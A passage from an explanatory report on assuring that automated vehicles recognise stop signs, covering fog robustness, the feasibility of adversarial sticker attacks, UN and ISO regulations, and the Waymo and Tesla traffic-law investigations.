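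People who took no part in the development then create a separate set of images for verification. The developers chose the model that scored best on the internal test images, and the best score among many candidates is likely to be a little too high because of luck. The new set includes the extremes of each feature and combinations that are hard for human drivers, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

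Fog is particularly difficult for the camera in the example. Hawkins wants evidence that the network detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. He uses DeepCert, which tests and partly proves resistance to haze, and reports that the selected network keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5, where half of the image's original contrast is left.

A driver would want to know what this means in metres. In uniform fog, the share of contrast left at a distance d is approximately

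exp(−3d / V),

where V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5 percent of the contrast remains. Half remains at about 0.23 V. For the network to meet its target at 80 metres, the visibility must therefore be at least about 350 metres. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, it meets the target only within 23 metres of the sign. From there, a car can brake gently to a stop only if it is travelling at 42 km/h or less.

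The result does not show that the network matches human drivers, because the example includes no test of them. A person can still just make out a dark object at a distance close to V, so in thick fog a driver may well see the sign before the network reliably detects it. The test also varies only the haze, and the network's limit may be lower if it is also raining.

Hawkins does not specify which haze level counts as "high" fog in the table. If it is above 0.5, the network fails the robustness requirement. He suggests that developers might then renegotiate the requirements so that the car operates only up to a set level of fog. That is a legitimate solution, but the car then needs a reliable way to measure fog, and the safety case needs evidence that the measurement works.

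### Damage without an attacker

The six features include severe damage and a half-covered sign, but no deliberate attack. This omission is consistent with the standards, since Hawkins limits the example to AI errors caused by inadequate performance and ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448. However, a car on a public road would still need evidence about deliberate attacks.

Testing with half of the sign covered does not show that the network can withstand a deliberate attack, because a network could detect signs partly covered by randomly placed leaves and still miss one with a smaller sticker that an attacker designed to prevent detection.

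It is also unclear which standard covers an altered sign. ISO's overview assigns the effects of weather and passive infrastructure to ISO 21448, and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to ISO/SAE 21434. A stop sign with a sticker on it is passive infrastructure, but the sticker may also be an attack. UNECE lists dozens of threats that manufacturers must consider, including forged messages, malware and sensor tampering. The list does not include altered road signs, although manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk. A safety team and a security team could each assume the other is responsible.

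It is unclear whether ISO/PAS 8800 covers attacks on signs. No heading in its table of contents mentions attacks, though ISO's August 2024 draft has headings for redundancy and robust learning, which could help against both weather and stickers. A manufacturer can avoid a gap by making one team responsible for all altered signs, whether the cause is vandalism, an attack or wind.

### How feasible is a sticker attack?

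Security engineers estimate a risk by combining the harm an attack could do with its likelihood. They rarely have data on how often people will try a new attack, so they rate how feasible it is instead. One of the methods in ISO/SAE 21434 scores the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs, and rates attacks that need less of these as more feasible.

Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, studied how hard it is to carry out a sticker attack in practice. They considered whether an analyst can reproduce the attack from its publication and whether it works under realistic conditions. They presented the study, *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, at the ECAI conference in 2023.

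They used the white-box version of GRAPHITE, a published attack with available code. GRAPHITE first calculates a pattern that may cover the whole sign and tests it in 100 simulated views. If the pattern fools the classifier in at least 80 percent of them, GRAPHITE removes the areas that contribute least and calculates a new pattern for the rest. It repeats this until the attack fails, then keeps the last pattern that worked.

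Reproducing the attack took considerable effort because the paper omitted some settings and Hamon and Junklewitz had to fix errors in the public code. Their version reached an average success rate of 75.4 percent, close to the published 77.5 percent. When they used a different set of simulated views, the rate fell to 55.0 percent, so the patterns were partly tailored to the original set.

To test realistic conditions, they used software to add variations, starting from a success rate of 70 percent. Brightening the image reduced the rate to 35 percent, and changing the perspective reduced it to 23 percent. Combining a brighter, more saturated image, a changed perspective, and a slightly rotated sticker printed in the wrong hue reduced it to 7 percent.

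They then printed patterns on ordinary paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. The attack was fairly robust to changes in lighting, but a small change in the camera's angle could make it fail. Hamon and Junklewitz describe this test only qualitatively. They conclude that the effort and expertise involved should currently lower the threat rating, especially as someone might get a similar effect by altering a sign at random.

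The 7 percent success rate is an average over many pairs of real and false labels, and the results varied widely between pairs. An attacker would choose a pair that works well, so the attack might win a vote over frames even though the average rate seems too low for that. The rate also probably counts only the label the attacker wanted. Some of the failures may therefore still have been misreadings, and almost any misreading of a stop sign is dangerous.

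The effort needed to reproduce an attack is also a weak basis for a lasting rating, because others can reuse the first person's work. Hamon and Junklewitz published their code, which makes the next attempt easier, and someone who receives a finished design needs only a printer.

Their last argument, that easier methods exist, justifies a lower rating for GRAPHITE but not for a missed stop sign. If the engineers rate each technique separately, they may give the sophisticated sticker a low rating and never consider a bag over the sign. They should therefore rate a missed stop sign by the easiest way to cause it.

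### Using the rating in the safety case

A feasibility rating is useful for deciding which evidence the safety case needs, but it cannot go directly into Hawkins's calculation. The calculation starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, and a "low" rating does not indicate how many altered signs a car will meet. Attackers may also all copy the same method once it becomes known.

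For a highly feasible attack, such as covering the sign, the developers could add a claim that the car stops at every mapped stop sign even if its camera detects nothing. They can test this on a track with a covered sign. The test also provides evidence that the car will stop when a sign is missing or covered by snow.

The cheap reflective patches that worked on production cars at night also deserve a fairly high rating. The developers could add them to the table as a seventh feature, but they would have to search for the most harmful positions instead of placing the patches at random, and count how many full approaches end without the car stopping.

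If an attack like GRAPHITE gets a low rating for now, the safety case should record that rating as an assumption and list the events that would overturn it, such as the release of reliable code or a successful test on a moving car. UNECE already requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments up to date and to report at least once a year on new attacks and whether their defences still work.

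The rating also affects how closely others check the car. Approval authorities test a sample of the security measures, and UNECE tells them to focus on risks that the manufacturer has rated as high in its own assessment. Rating sticker attacks as low therefore makes an independent test of them less likely. The authority can refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the listed threats, but altered signs are not among them.

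## Vehicles without a driver: UN rules and US investigations

The European approval test relies on the driver to catch a misread speed limit, but a driverless car has no driver to do so. Suppose a car's software would run one stop sign in 10,000, and an attentive driver catches 19 out of 20 of these mistakes, so that together they run one in 200,000. Without the driver, the same camera and software run 20 times as many. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, therefore argues that regulators should evaluate an automated driving system as a driver and hold it to enforceable standards.

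### Two UN texts and their legal status

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's forum for vehicle standards adopted two regulations on automated driving systems, the hardware and software that take over the whole driving task. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's type approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

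Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported an expected wait of about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. The regulation will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them have objected, so the earliest date is about 30 January 2027.

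The global regulation needs no such waiting period, but it doesn't bind manufacturers directly. Each country starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text and can decline if it gives a reason, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own cars, and the law firm Sidley expects in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the country will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least 31 July 2027, according to documents on GlobalAutoRegs. The proposed chapters cover topics including safety cases, roadworks and traffic laws that vary by location.

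### What the manufacturer has to show

Manufacturers need a safety management system, meaning procedures and responsibilities for finding and controlling risks from the first design until the last car is retired. Auditors check it periodically. The manufacturer also writes a safety case for the driving system and supports it with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. It must also show that its simulations are credible. The authority can then ask for demonstrations or further tests.

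The safety case has to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human, but neither standard has a numerical threshold. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained to the forum in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests.

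This has advantages over the European speed-limit test, which a car can pass after reading three clean signs that are missing from its map. A safety case can cover fog, worn signs and roadworks in the places where the car will drive. But the manufacturer proposes both the evidence and the measure of success. If it proposes a percentage of frames, as Hawkins does in his example, the car could meet that target and still miss some signs altogether. The assessor has to notice this, because the draft that Sidley describes sets no minimum.

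Consumer Reports raised a related objection to the draft, arguing that without objective criteria nobody can tell whether a system matches a careful human, and that without independent review a safety case may become a "documentation exercise". In its survey of American adults, 59 percent strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles and another 20 percent somewhat supported one. A guidance document submitted to the UN forum in November 2026 advises manufacturers and authorities on what evidence to use, but an earlier draft on GlobalAutoRegs says that such guidance adds no new duties.

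After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must notify authorities promptly of critical events, report significant ones within a short time, and report wider trends periodically. The European Commission has also proposed indicators that would reveal danger before a crash. In data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving well. That indicator would not detect a car running a stop sign at an empty junction, because there is no vehicle ahead. Finding that error requires an independent record of where the signs are.

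### Signs, stickers and the careful driver

The draft's main clause on perception, as quoted by Sidley, requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The draft also requires the car to obey traffic rules within its operational design domain, which it can hardly do without knowing what the signs require. But neither Sidley's account nor Consumer Reports' mentions traffic signs or manipulated camera images.

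The AAMVA (2026), an association of American licensing authorities, wanted more explicit wording. In February, it asked for provisions for developers to program vehicles to recognise and obey local traffic control devices and speed limits, and to update the vehicles when local rules change. A general duty to obey the rules covers police officers, road markings and temporary limits without listing them all, and leaves the manufacturer free to use a map, but it may mean that sign reading is never tested separately.

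The comparison with a human driver could still bring altered signs into the safety case. Many of the stickers look like graffiti, and a careful driver stops at a stop sign with graffiti on it, so a car that doesn't stop has done worse than the benchmark. An assessor could request tests with stickers on this basis, though the published summaries don't require it. The argument is weaker for a sign hidden under a bag, which human drivers would also miss unless they knew the junction.

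UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, addresses deliberate attacks. The manufacturer needs a certified cybersecurity management system covering development, production and use, and the certificate lasts at most three years. Each vehicle type also needs a risk assessment and tests.

The regulation's list of threats includes manipulated inputs, such as false satellite-navigation signals, but not altered road signs. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign doesn't touch any component of the car. The sticker arguably attacks the camera's software through its input, and the duty to consider unlisted risks supports this reading, but a manufacturer could argue the opposite. In September 2026, the responsible UN working party approved a supplement clarifying the regulation's scope, but the summary on GlobalAutoRegs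 doesn't mention signs.

### Waymo and the school-bus stop arm

American school buses carry a small stop sign on a hinged arm. When children get on or off, the driver swings the arm out and switches on flashing red lights, and other traffic generally has to stop. No map can show where this sign will be, so an autonomous car has to rely on its sensors to detect it.

In September 2025, a Waymo vehicle with no one in the driver's seat drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while the bus's stop arm was out and its lights were flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, covering about 2,000 vehicles. Waymo said its car had approached from an angle at which the lights and the sign were not visible. If so, the cameras never had a usable view of the sign, so the network did not misread it, and more frames from the same position would not have helped.

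The school district in Austin, Texas, also reported in November 2025 that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these incidents happened after Waymo had told the district that it had updated the software. In one case, according to the district, a pupil had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road.

Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December 2025. It had finished installing the remedy, a software update, by 17 November. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry into the Austin cases. By then, the district had counted more than 20 cases.

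The recall describes software that could let the cars pass a stopped bus with its arm out and its lights flashing. It doesn't attribute this to perception, the map or the driving decision. A car might fail to detect the arm, detect it but misjudge whether it applied, or stop correctly and then set off too early. Each error needs a different remedy, and a better sign classifier would help only with the first. The 19 cases are therefore evidence that the cars repeatedly broke a traffic law, but they don't provide an error rate for sign recognition. The district also didn't report how many stopped buses the cars had correctly stopped for.

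### Tesla's red lights and wrong-way turns

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and makes turns, but a driver has to watch and intervene when necessary. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic-law violations while the system was in use. The reports included 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries.

One group of reports concerned red lights. In six of them, a Tesla approached a red light, continued into the junction and crashed, and four of these crashes injured someone. The other group concerned lane violations, such as crossing a double yellow line or trying to turn the wrong way onto a road despite wrong-way signs. By early December, NHTSA had identified at least 80 violations, of which 62 came from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla's reports and four from the media.

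Some drivers alleged that the car had failed to detect a traffic light correctly or had displayed the wrong colour, which would be a perception error. NHTSA set out to examine whether the system could detect traffic lights, lane markings and wrong-way signs, and whether it responded to them properly. A car that turns past a wrong-way sign may have failed to read it, or may have read it but planned a bad route or followed an incorrect map. The investigation's opening record doesn't show which of these happened.

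Several of the red-light cases happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and Tesla took action to correct the problem there. The layout, the map or the position of the lights could each make errors repeat at one place, but the cases don't show which was responsible. Voting over frames cannot remove errors of this kind.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 February 2026 to answer its detailed questions. The case was then still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and had not led to a recall. An older NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024, is more directly about perception. It examines whether Full Self-Driving can detect poor visibility and respond to it. NHTSA opened it after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Those crashes did not concern traffic signs either.

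All these Teslas had a driver who was supposed to correct the system. The crashes show that drivers sometimes fail to do this, possibly because they trusted the car or had too little time. A driver is therefore better than no check, but not as reliable as some safety arguments assume when they treat the driver as a perfect one.

### Why an altered sign might leave no trace

No crash is publicly known to have resulted from an adversarially altered sign. Neither the Waymo nor the Tesla investigation began with a suspicion of tampering. The known successful attacks on production cars, such as McAfee's strip of tape and the reflective patches, come from researchers' own tests.

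How much this absence proves depends on the chance that somebody would recognise such a crash. If investigators identify an altered sign as the cause with probability q, the chance that N such crashes all go unrecognised is

(1 − q)ᴺ,

assuming that each investigation is independent. With q at 50 percent, five crashes would leave no record only 3 percent of the time. With q at 1 percent, almost 300 crashes would still have a 5 percent chance of leaving none. Nobody has measured q, and there are reasons to think it is low.

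The first obstacle is that regulators never learn of many errors. NHTSA (2026) requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated systems, and it recently streamlined the requirements to reduce the burden on companies. They need not report a car that runs an altered stop sign but hits nothing. The Austin cases became known because the school buses carried cameras that recorded passing cars, and an ordinary junction usually has no such camera. NHTSA opened the Waymo investigation over one incident, but thought there had probably been others, given how many miles the cars had driven.

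Even after a crash, an investigator may see only graffiti or tape on a sign and have no reason to connect it with the car's behaviour. A projected pattern leaves no residue, and witnesses cannot see infrared light. Consumer Reports wants crash reports to state whether the system was outside its operational design domain, whether a relevant part failed and whether a remote worker was involved. These details would help investigators but would not reveal that someone had put a sticker on a sign.

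Recorded images might show a sign that the car misread. A May 2026 proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) specifies images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, a car covers 97 metres in seven seconds, so the images would show the whole approach to a stop sign at the junction where it crashed. They would not show a speed-limit sign that the car had misread half a kilometre earlier, 36 seconds before the crash. To cover that case, the car would also have to save an image of each sign whose limit it is still following.

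Investigators would then need to know how the software interpreted the images. If the system has a separate sign classifier, they can replay the frames and check whether the label was wrong. Some newer cars use one network for everything from the camera image to the driving decision, so there may be no label to inspect. In October 2026, Japan warned the UN drafting group that such end-to-end systems make it hard to reproduce an error or find the root cause of an accident.

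There are also good reasons to think sticker attacks are rare. They need preparation, most of them failed on the production cars that Wang's team tested, and someone who wants to cause a crash can just remove the sign. Many attacks would probably have attracted attention by now. But their rarity is little evidence that cars can resist them. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from zero known crashes without knowing how many altered signs cars have passed, and a manufacturer cannot use the lack of known crashes in a safety case as evidence that its cars would read such a sign correctly.
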